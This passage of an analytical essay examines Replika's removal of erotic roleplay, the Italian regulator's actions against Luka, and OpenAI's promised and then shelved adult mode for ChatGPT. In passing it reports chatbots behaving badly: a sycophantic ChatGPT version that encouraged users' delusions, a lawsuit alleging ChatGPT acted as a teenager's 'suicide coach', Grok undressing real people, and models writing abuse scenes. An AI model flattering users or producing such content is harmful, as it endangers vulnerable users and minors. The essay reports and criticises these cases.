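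The order and the removal may also have had a common cause. In January, users and journalists were complaining that Replika sexually harassed people. The Garante relied on press reports and reviews that made similar complaints, which Luka could also read. A regulator and a company that respond to the same bad publicity tend to act at about the same time, even if neither influences the other.

There are still good reasons to think the order mattered. Kuyda's PG-13 standard fits the Garante's complaint better than her own explanation does. A company that can't tell its adult users from minors, and has just heard from a regulator that this is illegal, can protect itself by making the product suitable for teenagers. Luka also had to think about the rest of Europe. The Garante explains in its 2025 decision that when a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act against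 it on its own territory, so any of the others could have followed Italy.

However, Luka had a less drastic remedy. It could block Italy, where it had few users, and add an age gate everywhere else. It did both, and neither step required it to take erotic roleplay away from adults in other countries. In early 2024, long after Luka had introduced the age gate and the Garante had suspended the block, people who had joined since the cut-off still couldn't have sexual conversations. Fear of the February 2023 order doesn't explain that well.

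Kuyda also denied that investors had influenced the change. Tong describes a suggestive parallel at Character.ai, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. The company removed pornographic content from its app and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, at a valuation of about $1 billion. (Character.ai said that it had never supported pornographic content.) The Italian order did not apply to Character.ai, so companies in this business evidently had other reasons to remove sexual content. The evidence of investor pressure at Luka is weaker. The company was profitable and had raised most of its money years before. Two of its board members came from the venture capital firms Khosla Ventures and ACME Capital, but neither answered Tong's questions about the changes.

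App stores gave Luka an ongoing reason to be cautious. Luka told the Garante that Replika already had Apple's highest age rating, 17 and over, so it could not have moved to a stricter category if Apple had objected to the content. But there is no sign that Apple objected in early 2023. In March, Luka restored sexual conversations for many thousands of people in an app with the same rating, which it is unlikely to have done if Apple had forced the removal.

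The harassment complaints fit the timing of the removal best, but they don't explain why Luka removed the feature for people who wanted it. Several complainants had asked for it to be opt-in.

If Luka sincerely changed its standards, that would explain why the removal was so broad and why the company kept the rule for new users even though, according to Kuyda, it cost some revenue. This explanation fits less well with Luka's decision to give legacy users the old models back six weeks later, though Luka could have kept its new standards and still made an exception for people it had hurt.

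Luka was probably already uneasy about sexual content after the complaints in January, and the Italian order probably made it act faster and more drastically than it otherwise would have. If so, Kuyda was right that the Garante hadn't forced the decision, but "nothing to do with" was too strong. A single internal company message from the last week of January could overturn this conclusion. The letters can't settle the matter, because Luka wrote all of them after the removal, to an authority it wanted something from.

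They do establish that Luka described one policy differently to different audiences, and that it was prepared to give up sexual conversations for adults in Italy in order to reopen there. Both facts favour the convenience explanation of how Luka handled the policy from March onwards, but they are weaker evidence of why it adopted the policy.

### The fine and the appeal

On 14 July 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had met all six conditions and would apply the new measures in Italy when the service reopened. The Garante still continued its case over Luka's earlier conduct, and in February 2024 it formally notified the company of the alleged breaches. Luka did not reply or ask for a hearing.

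The Garante decided the case on 10 April 2025, judging Luka by the state of the service on 2 February 2023. It found three main failings. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each way it used people's data, its privacy policy was incomplete, partly misleading and available only in English, and the company had not checked users' ages. The missing age check counts as a breach of data law because a company that offers a service only to adults has no need for children's data, and without a check it will collect that data anyway.

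The Garante dropped another charge about children's consent because it accepted that Luka did not offer Replika to minors. This was lenient, since the Garante's own 2023 order had quoted terms of service that let minors use Replika with a parent's permission.

It also tested the current age checks and found them easy to defeat. A child could register with a false date of birth, later change it to the real one in the profile, and keep using the app. A user rejected by the age gate could try again with a different email address in a private browser window. The software meant to detect minors from their conversations reacted only when someone stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then just asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

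The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and the remaining problems with its privacy policy. It redacted the amount of the fine in the published decision, but its press release of 19 May 2025, *AI*, gives the figure as €5 million. At the same time, the Garante announced a second inquiry, into how Luka had developed and trained Replika's language model. The regulator asked what kinds of personal data the company had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymized the data.

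The Garante never ruled on whether a company may offer sexual conversations to adults. It took a similar approach to Character.AI in 2026, when it fined the company €158,000 over data protection failings and weak safeguards for minors. Il Post's *Il Garante della privacy ha multato il chatbot Character.AI* (2026) reports that the company got 120 days to improve its age checks, make minors' profiles private by default and prevent blocked minors from opening new accounts.

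Luka appealed its fine, and the Garante's pages on the case still describe the appeal as pending. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling on the appeal or a result from the second inquiry.

A judgment in another case may affect the appeal. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine the Garante had imposed on OpenAI. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court found the Garante was the wrong authority to decide the case and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company established in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for its conduct across the EU. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary nine months before the Garante issued its fine, so the court held that the case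 should have moved to Ireland.

Luka had made a similar argument in its letter of 8 May 2023, claiming that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands and that staff there took part in decisions about data. The Garante dismissed the claim for lack of evidence. Luka had not given the name or address of any Dutch company, and Replika's terms of service described Luka as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

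Luka is therefore in a weaker position than OpenAI was. On ADVANT Nctm's reading, any national authority may act until a company has a recognised EU establishment, and Luka had not even shown that it had an establishment. Other courts may also not follow the OpenAI ruling. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* finds the ruling's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive.

### Whether Replika is available in Italy

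Accounts of Replika's status in Italy conflict. Frederick Bingham, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that the 2025 decision reaffirmed the Garante's ban, and that the June 2023 decision temporarily limited Replika's use of data.

The Garante's text supports neither statement. The Garante imposed the limitation in February 2023 and suspended it on conditions that June. In 2025 it ordered Luka to improve its privacy policy and age checks, but did not order it to leave the country. So Italy has had no unconditional ban on Replika since the summer of 2023.

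Luka had probably reopened Replika in Italy by April 2025. The Garante's 2025 decision doesn't say so, but it describes in the present tense how a child could register and keep access. It also objects that the privacy policy is still only in English, which would make little sense if Italians could not use the service. If Luka kept the promise it made in June 2023, the Italian version offers romance to paying adults but no sexual conversations, even to those who had them before February 2023.

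## What did OpenAI promise adult users, and when?

In September and October 2025, Sam Altman publicly argued for something like an adult's right to erotic roleplay with ChatGPT. Luka never made such an argument about Replika. OpenAI has published its rules on sexual content since 2024, so readers can check whether the company held this principle before it had a product to promote with it.

### The September post

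Altman's post of 16 September 2025 was mainly about protecting teenagers. His one concrete promise about romance was that ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, "but if an adult user asks for it, they should get it". It would not flirt with teenagers even if they asked. Some people who complained about Replika in January 2023 had wanted much the same arrangement. Altman did not mention erotica and gave no date.

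The general principle of extending freedom to adults is much looser. The limit on "causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom" leaves OpenAI to decide whose harm counts, how likely and serious it must be, and whether growing dependence on a chatbot is a harm. Altman also wrote of "very broad bounds of safety", which suggests that he had only serious harms in mind. Still, employees could cite the limit on harm either to refuse erotica because some users will come to depend on it or to allow it because most won't, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken this promise.

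The words about other people's freedom would rule out sexual images of a real person who had not consented to them, but they hardly affect a private conversation between an adult and a chatbot.

Altman was more definite about age. He said that OpenAI puts safety before privacy and freedom for teenagers, and that when it is unsure of someone's age, that person gets the under-18 version. An adult whom the software can't classify and who doesn't want to hand over an ID therefore gets that version too. Altman admitted that his principles conflicted and that not everyone would agree with how OpenAI had resolved the conflict. This is modest evidence of sincerity, because a company that used freedom only as a slogan would have little reason to point out where it was restricting freedom.

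OpenAI was also under pressure to speak publicly. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), Vaishnavi J, a consultant who used to run youth policy at Meta, counted three posts on teenagers from the company in two weeks. Vaishnavi J praised OpenAI's candour about the trade-offs but thought lawsuits and bad headlines had forced it to address them.

### Erotica for verified adults

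On 14 October Altman went further, in a post on X. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes Altman's reasoning. OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The company had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. In December, as it rolled out "age-gating" more fully, it would allow "even more, like erotica for verified adults". (By age-gating Altman meant age prediction and verification, not an age gate in the usual sense.)

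This is a soft paternalist's argument for lifting a restriction. A company may have to restrict everyone if it has no other way to protect vulnerable users, but once it has one, it no longer has a good reason to restrict the rest. The argument is sound if the mental health problems really had been mitigated, but the post gave no figures to show that they had.

The same post made the claim harder to rely on, because Altman also promised a version of ChatGPT that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o", according to Fortune (2025). Users attached to GPT-4o had been upset when OpenAI replaced it that August. OpenAI was therefore planning two changes within a few weeks of each other, one to make ChatGPT more personable and one to make it more sexual. Safety measures that worked for the restrained version might not work as well for the new one.

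Altman did not define erotica, and The Nightly's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift* noted that it was unclear what would qualify. The definition matters because a short story and an erotic roleplay raise different worries about attachment. By March 2026 OpenAI had limited the plan to text, excluding erotic images, voice and video, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. The same article reports that a spokeswoman called the material smut rather than pornography. The plan would allow sexual conversations, which suggests that it included roleplay. Altman said from the start that only people who asked for such material would get it, as Attitude's *ChatGPT to introduce ‘erotica for verified adults’* reports.

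The announcement drew so much criticism that Altman posted again the next day. He wrote that erotica was "just one example" of the greater freedom OpenAI meant to give adults. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) reproduces much of the post, including the remark about the "moral police" and a comparison with R-rated films.

In September Altman had said OpenAI would extend freedom without causing "harm", but in this second post he said it would not allow "things that cause harm to others". The new wording is close to Mill's harm principle and would leave adults free to take risks with their own wellbeing. Altman made an exception for users in a mental health crisis, whom OpenAI would treat very differently. A soft paternalist would agree with this exception. The Daily Beast pointed out that Altman did not explain what counts as harm to others or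 how OpenAI would recognise a crisis.

Altman added that the company would try to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic." That is difficult when those goals conflict with what the user asks for. Someone may want an erotic conversation every evening and also want to find a partner. If ChatGPT brings up finding a partner when the user has only mentioned wanting the conversation, many adults would call that paternalistic, even if they were later grateful for it.

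The comparison with films supports an age limit, but it is less helpful on the problem that had made OpenAI cautious. A chatbot adapts to each user and continues for as long as they like, whereas an R-rated film is the same for every viewer and ends after about two hours.

### The "sexbot avatar"

Two months before the announcement, Altman told the YouTuber Cleo Abram that OpenAI tried not to launch products that would "juice growth or revenue" but be "very misaligned" with its long-term mission. The Singju Post dates the interview to 8 August 2025. When Abram asked for an example, Altman replied, "Well, we haven’t put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet," according to O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*.

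Critics quickly compared the two statements. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* stressed that Altman had admitted the company was "tempted". Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) took the August remark as a dig at Elon Musk, whose company xAI had added a lingerie-wearing anime character to its chatbot Grok in July.

The statements don't strictly contradict each other. A company designs an avatar like that to attract users and keep them coming back, whether or not they were looking for sex. Writing an erotic scene for an adult who asks for one is closer to what ChatGPT already did with other kinds of fiction. Someone who cares about autonomy could object to the avatar because it manipulates people and still allow the scene because the user chose it.

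But Altman did not draw that distinction in either October post as the press quoted them, even though it would have been the obvious answer to the charge of hypocrisy. The August remark also shows that Altman knew sexual features could bring in users and money, but it does not show that this was the motive in October.

### What the Model Spec has said about erotica

OpenAI was debating erotic uses of its models before the Model Spec existed. Steven Adler, who led product safety at the company, described an early debate in an essay for The New York Times, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. In spring 2021, his team found that a customer's text-based role-playing game built on OpenAI's models kept turning into sexual fantasy. In one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were classed as "explicitly lewd". Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI had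 started it. After "months of debate over user freedom", OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

If Adler's memory is right, people at OpenAI took users' freedom seriously four years before Altman's posts but restricted it anyway. Adler writes that the team had no tools for managing erotic use safely and worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, but did not see erotica itself as the problem.

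In its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) instructed its models not to produce content unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica. But in a comment beside the rule, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, OpenAI said people should have "the flexibility to use our services as they see fit", as long as they followed its usage policies. It also said it was exploring whether it could "responsibly" offer such content in age-appropriate contexts.

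OpenAI therefore stated the principle at least 17 months before Altman promised erotica. This is evidence against the simplest version of the convenience explanation, that the company invented a commitment to freedom in October 2025 to justify a product. But OpenAI published the principle and the product idea in the same comment, so the timing doesn't show that the principle came first.

In February 2025 OpenAI expanded its Model Spec to 63 pages and made intellectual freedom one of three core principles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. Nolan reports that OpenAI called the change a move away from "AI paternalism". Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes this line from the document: "To maximize freedom for our users, only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited."

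The policy was stricter than that line suggests. OpenAI used the label "prohibited" for content its models must never produce. It labeled erotica "sensitive", which meant models could write it only in special contexts, and an adult simply wanting an erotic story was not one of them.

The version of 27 October 2025, published two weeks after Altman's promise, kept the rule. In an example from OpenAI (2025), a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should offer one that is "non-graphic but still steamy". In the comment beside the rule, OpenAI said it was exploring "how" to allow erotica, whereas in 2024 it had been exploring "whether" it could. It no longer mentioned that people should be able to use its services as they see fit, and gave as its reason that many users and developers had expressed support for a "grown-up mode".

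OpenAI ranks the rules in the Model Spec by who can override them. It wrote that, to "avoid being paternalistic", it prefers to put as many rules as possible in the lowest rank, where even a hint from the user can override them. The erotica rule was in the second-highest rank, which only OpenAI can override. The rule against insulting people was much lower, so a user could get ChatGPT to mock their baldness but not to write explicit sex.

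OpenAI may have been sincere despite this ranking. The rule covered gore as well as erotica, so the company was not singling out sex. OpenAI also said it uses this rank for rules that may need to vary with a user's age. It could therefore lift the ban for verified adults and keep it for everyone else, as Altman had promised. Until it did, adults could not opt out of the ban.

Later versions of the Model Spec cover teenagers and freedom in general more fully. In December 2025 OpenAI put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 above all its other goals, including user freedom, according to Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness*. On 25 March 2026, in the same month that it shelved the adult mode, OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom", and that it did not want to be "adjudicating morality at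 a very broad level".

OpenAI made those remarks while explaining why its models should follow instructions and not refuse them based on the models' own view of what is good for society. This principle limits what a model may decide for a user, so OpenAI could follow it and still choose to leave things out of the product.

The same is true of the revision of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is closer to the philosophers' idea of autonomy than Altman's talk of using tools the way one wants, because it includes understanding as well as choice. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really'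 wants" risks paternalism. In its summary of OpenAI's changelog, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) mentions new guidance on context, human oversight and agency, but no change to the rule on erotica.

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI gave user autonomy an increasingly prominent place in its general principles, but it did not release the feature that Altman had presented as an example of that principle. Its emphasis on autonomy is consistent with not releasing the feature, because OpenAI has written that it would like to offer erotica if it can do so responsibly, but never that respect for autonomy obliges it to.

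### The pressures of autumn 2025

In the few months when OpenAI made its promises, it faced legal pressure, mostly about minors, and commercial pressure to loosen its rules for adults.

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as their son's "suicide coach". The case concerns a danger that Adler's team had worried about in 2021, a vulnerable person's intense relationship with a chatbot, though it is not about sexual content. By March 2026 OpenAI faced several lawsuits over its alleged role in users' suicides (Thubron, 2026, *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*).

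On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and limit their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Altman published his post on teen safety five days later.

On 13 October, the day before Altman promised erotica, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that has been in force since 1 January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't stop adults from having sexual conversations with chatbots.

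On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably have erotic conversations with them. O'Brien reports that the technology industry lobbied heavily against the bill. Such a law would have made erotica much riskier for a company with many teenage users and imperfect age checks. The veto may have made the announcement easier, but it can't explain the plan, because OpenAI had told developers earlier in October that it would support "mature (18+) experiences" once age verification was in place, as Futurism reported.

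The Supreme Court had already strengthened the legal basis for age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025 and still in force, it upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court accepted that adults have a right to see such material, but held that they have no constitutional right to avoid proving their age first. ChatGPT probably falls far below the one-third threshold, so the Texas law did not force OpenAI to do anything. But the Court had endorsed the exchange Altman offered in September, in which adults give up some privacy to get access.

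These pressures gave OpenAI a reason to separate users by age. It could respond to the lawsuits and regulators by restricting teenagers, and relax its rules for adults without breaking any of these laws. A company would choose that arrangement whether it believed in adult autonomy or wanted to limit its liability and keep its adult customers.

OpenAI also stood to make money from adult content. It was losing more than it earned, and O'Brien reports that it had to justify a valuation of $500 billion. Zilan Qian, a researcher at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, told O'Brien that subscriptions weren't bringing in much, "so having erotic content will bring them quick money". Qian's own research put the number of active users of chatbots made for romance or sex at about 29 million. Nolan cites a study by the investment firm Ark Invest of a market once dominated by OnlyFans, a site where people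 sell sexual content to subscribers. The study found that adult AI platforms had raised their share of that market from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year.

These figures show demand, but not that OpenAI would have profited from meeting it. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban thought the plan would "backfire hard", because parents and schools would block ChatGPT if they thought children might access explicit material. If Cuban was right, the promise was bad for OpenAI's business, which makes greed a weaker explanation for it.

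The image-sharing site Civitai had already run into trouble with mature content. Its chief executive, Justin Maier, told O'Brien that the site had allowed it because "we wanted to ultimately give the control to the user" and because there was a lot of interest in it. His reasons, much like OpenAI's, combined freedom and growth. Users went on to make sexual images of children and of celebrities. Under pressure from credit card processors, among others, Civitai blocked fake images of real people in 2025, and engagement fell.

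xAI's example became less tempting too. Thubron reports that people flooded X with images in which Grok had undressed real people, some of them minors. Some regions banned the chatbot, and xAI had to change it. By March 2026, when OpenAI put its own plan on hold, it was turning its attention to products for businesses.

### Adler, other critics and OpenAI's replies

Altman's remark about the moral police was a reply to people who object to erotica itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez names the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, among the critics who prompted it. It is a reasonable reply to them, but Cuban had a different complaint. He insisted that he was worried about children forming emotional relationships with AI without their parents' knowledge, not about adults' access to erotica.

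OpenAI's practical answer to that, which it gave to Nolan, was that it would rely on age prediction and give adults ways to prove their age. This is the right kind of answer, but its value depends on how often the software is wrong. Vaishnavi J had asked in September what level of accuracy would be good enough when a mistake means treating a 13-year-old as an adult.

Adler's objection concerned adults as well. He wrote that in 2021 his team "didn't want to be morality police", and he accepted that the ban could end once the risks were under control. But he complained that Altman had declared them under control with little evidence, and wrote that if OpenAI "truly believes it's ready to bring back erotica, it should prove it".

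Adler gave reasons for not taking the company's word. In spring 2025 OpenAI released, then withdrew, a version of ChatGPT that encouraged users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested the model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adler says this can be tested with less than $10 worth of computing power. In the week of his essay, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking. Adler welcomed them but pointed out that they included no earlier figures, so nobody outside the company could tell whether anything had improved. He wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter.

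Adler had left OpenAI about a year earlier, so he could not know what its internal tests showed by October 2025. His request is still fair, because the soft paternalist's case for lifting the restriction depends on the claim he wanted OpenAI to prove. People who believe in adult autonomy should also support the request, because adults can only make an informed choice about a risk if the company tells them how large it is.

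Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* used the essay to argue for binding laws instead of voluntary promises. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* described the plan as the act of a company losing money and facing accusations that its chatbot had led people to harm themselves.

A more recent criticism challenges the idea of a separate, freer version for adults. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026, Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argued that the company had admitted it could make its chatbot less harmful and had chosen not to do so for adults. For example, the teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. On this view, "treat adult users like adults" is a flattering name for leaving profitable but harmful features switched on. Elgan's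 argument is weak for features that adults want and understand, since most people accept that adults may do things that teenagers may not. It is stronger for features that nobody asked for, because an adult who never requested a chatbot that talks as if it had feelings has not exercised any freedom by getting one.

OpenAI responded to the worry about attachment in March 2026, when a spokeswoman said that the company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need relationships in the real world, according to Hindustan Times. She also said that OpenAI had a plan to monitor the adult mode's long-term effects, good and bad. Monitoring might have produced the evidence that Adler wanted, but only after the feature had launched.

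## Why did OpenAI delay and then shelve the adult mode?

OpenAI missed the December 2025 date that Altman had set for erotica, then missed a second date, and in March 2026 put the adult mode on hold indefinitely. Its explanation changed during that time. Most of what outsiders know about the internal dispute comes from two reports published that March in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, both of which relied partly on unnamed sources.

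### What OpenAI said at each delay

Altman had promised erotica as part of a fuller rollout of age checks, but OpenAI did not begin rolling out age prediction until 20 January 2026. A December launch would therefore have broken the company's own condition. OpenAI also had other priorities. Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* cites a report that Altman declared a "code red" in a December memo and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026. That month, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's apps, said the adult mode would arrive in the first quarter, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age*.

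When OpenAI released age prediction in January, it wrote that the system would protect teenagers and that it also "enables us to treat adults like adults". This seemed to remove the main obstacle to the adult mode. In February, Android Authority found traces of a feature called "Naughty chats" in the app, so OpenAI was evidently still building the mode.

In early March, though, a spokesperson said OpenAI was postponing the launch to work on things that mattered to more users, such as the model's intelligence and personality. "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults," the spokesperson said, according to Tom's Guide, but "getting the experience right will take more time". Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) concluded from this that the team was just shifting priorities and had not run into roadblocks.

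Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported obstacles to the launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. OpenAI still planned to release the mode, and Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, put the expected launch about a month away.

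On 26 March OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that the adult mode was on hold with no release date. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company said it wanted long-term research on erotic chats and on users' attachment to AI, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". OpenAI also said it wanted to concentrate on productivity tools and drop "side quests", among them its video app Sora, which it had closed that week. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* reports that when AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add".

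The research reason undercuts Altman's October claim that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health issues. OpenAI could have reduced the harm from ordinary conversations without knowing how erotic ones affect people, so both statements can be true. But Altman had used that claim to justify promising erotica. In March OpenAI in effect gave up that claim and moved close to the position of Adler, its former head of product safety, who had asked for proof before any launch.

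### The wellbeing council

OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing and AI a few hours before Altman's announcement. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes it as a group of eight researchers and experts. Their fields included psychology and cognitive neuroscience, according to NDTV.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the council's members unanimously opposed the adult mode when OpenAI briefed them on it in January. They expected AI erotica to make some users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and thought minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder recounts that the company had already told the council it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

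OpenAI chose these advisers, so it can't easily dismiss them as hostile, and eight experts seldom agree. But their warning was a forecast, since nobody had released an erotic ChatGPT, and the best-known suicide case, Adam Raine's, was not about sexual content. The adviser seems to have reasoned that users' bond with the chatbot made those conversations dangerous and that sex would strengthen it. That is plausible, and the research OpenAI later promised could test it.

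Altman announced the feature before the council could advise on it, and the announcement surprised OpenAI's staff too. A company with a settled policy on adult freedom would probably have told the people who had to carry it out beforehand. But someone who believes strongly in a principle may well announce a feature based on it too early.

### Objections from staff

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff worried that people would use the mode compulsively and drift towards more extreme material, and that the chats would crowd out real friendships and romances. According to the Financial Times, some employees doubted whether erotica fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making AI benefit humanity. One senior employee left over the issue and told the paper, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family" (quoted in Engadget).

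Someone who values autonomy should take some of these objections more seriously than others. Compulsive use is a problem on almost any view, because a person who can't stop is not clearly choosing to go on. The departing employee's remark is a view about how people ought to live. Many people share it, but an adult who knows the risks and prefers the chatbot's company is the sort of person Mill wanted to protect from interference for their own good.

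The best-known internal critic was Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy. OpenAI fired her in January, soon after she raised concerns about the adult mode, according to the Wall Street Journal report that TechRadar summarises. OpenAI said it fired her over an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", and not over her objections. The public record doesn't show who is right, so the case is poor evidence of how OpenAI treated dissent, although the timing looks bad for the company.

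### Illegal scenarios in the output

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers also found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes involving bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out, according to the Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a similar struggle to permit erotica while blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and child abuse. These accounts are more specific than Kuyda's similar explanation for the removal at Replika because they name the kinds of output that went wrong.

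This objection is hard to call paternalistic. Giving users something other than the love scene between two adults they asked for doesn't respect their choice, and a company may refuse to produce material about child abuse for reasons other than the reader's own good. But the underlying problem is one of engineering, so it justifies waiting until engineers solve it. On its own, it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed long-term research on attachment.

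### Investors and the "relatively small upside"

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The Next Web wrote that this may have been the decisive objection. The recent scandal over Grok's sexual images had shown the investors the risk. They were more interested in a "super app" combining ChatGPT with coding tools, which OpenAI could sell to businesses.

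Critics had assumed in October that OpenAI wanted to allow erotica to make money. The investors' complaint doesn't prove them wrong, because a market big enough to transform a small company can be trivial for one worth hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the Wall Street Journal report, Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, although this may refer to the August 2025 interview about the "sexbot avatar".

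If the investors were right that adult mode would add little revenue and endanger OpenAI's reputation, the convenience explanation accounts for the withdrawal better than for the promise. A company that cares about revenue and reputation would drop such a product. The same motives explain Altman's promise only if OpenAI misjudged the market in October or wanted the goodwill of users who were angry about losing GPT-4o. Both are possible. It is also possible that Altman meant what he said about adults and that the investors did not care.

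### How many teenagers would have passed as adults

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age prediction had at one point taken minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT every week. If the rate held for all of them, the software would have treated 12 million teenagers as adults:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

That figure is an upper bound on how many teenagers these errors would have exposed to erotica in a week, and the real number would probably have been much lower. Altman had said that only people who asked for erotica would get it, and many teenagers would not ask. Teenagers who give their true age at sign-up also go into the under-18 version, however the software classifies them. As an invented example, if half of the 100 million gave their true age, the software would misjudge 6 million of the rest as adults. If one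 in five of those looked for erotica, 1.2 million would reach it, which is still a great many children.

The bound also leaves out teenagers who use a parent's account, which estimating the account holder's age can't reliably prevent. NDTV describes the 12% as a share of tests, so the rate among real users could have been higher or lower.

Press reports of the Financial Times article give a different error rate. The Next Web puts it at approximately 10% and takes this to mean that the software could misclassify one in ten users. Engadget says it is higher than 10%, which would be compatible with 12%. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, covering the same news, gives 12%. If the 10% figure is also the share of minors mistaken for adults, 10 million minors would get through. If it is the share of all users misclassified, it includes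 adults mistaken for teenagers and can't be used to calculate how many minors would get through.

OpenAI told both newspapers that its software performed in line with the rest of the industry, and told the Wall Street Journal that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both may be true, but an error rate that is acceptable for deciding who sees a gory story may be too high for deciding who gets an AI sexual partner, even if it is typical of the industry.

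OpenAI could have reduced the 12% by requiring more certainty before treating someone as an adult. Systems of this kind usually give each account a score, and the company chooses the cutoff. A stricter cutoff lets fewer teenagers pass, but it also puts more adults in the version for teenagers. Wrongly restricting just 5% of adults would inconvenience 5 million people for every 100 million adult users. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) shows that OpenAI had already chosen to err on the side of restricting adults.

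TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults minded the extra click less than having a chatbot misjudge their age and having to hand over more personal details to correct it. An adult mode would have made it harder to choose between wrongly flagging adults and letting teenagers through, because letting a teenager through would have done more damage. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to put still more adults through the check.

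OpenAI has a small financial reason to avoid classifying adults as teenagers. It shows no ads in accounts it treats as teenagers', but according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live*, it was about to show them to everyone else. Each adult it mistook for a teenager would then cost it advertising revenue. There is no evidence that this has influenced how OpenAI configures its software.

### Why identity checks would not have been enough

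OpenAI could have asked everyone who wanted the adult mode for a document or a selfie. It already used the firm Persona to run such checks on adults whom its software had mistaken for minors. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI planned to check everyone. The Decoder reports that the app's code for the feature, named "Citron Mode", provided for age verification, while The Next Web writes that the company relied on prediction rather than hard identity checks.

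If OpenAI had required every user of the mode to verify their age through Persona, the 12% would have mattered much less, because a teenager whom the software mistook for an adult would still have had to pass that check. When Persona asks for both an ID and a live selfie, it compares the two faces, so borrowing a parent's driving licence would not work. Some 17-year-olds would pass if they only had to provide a selfie.

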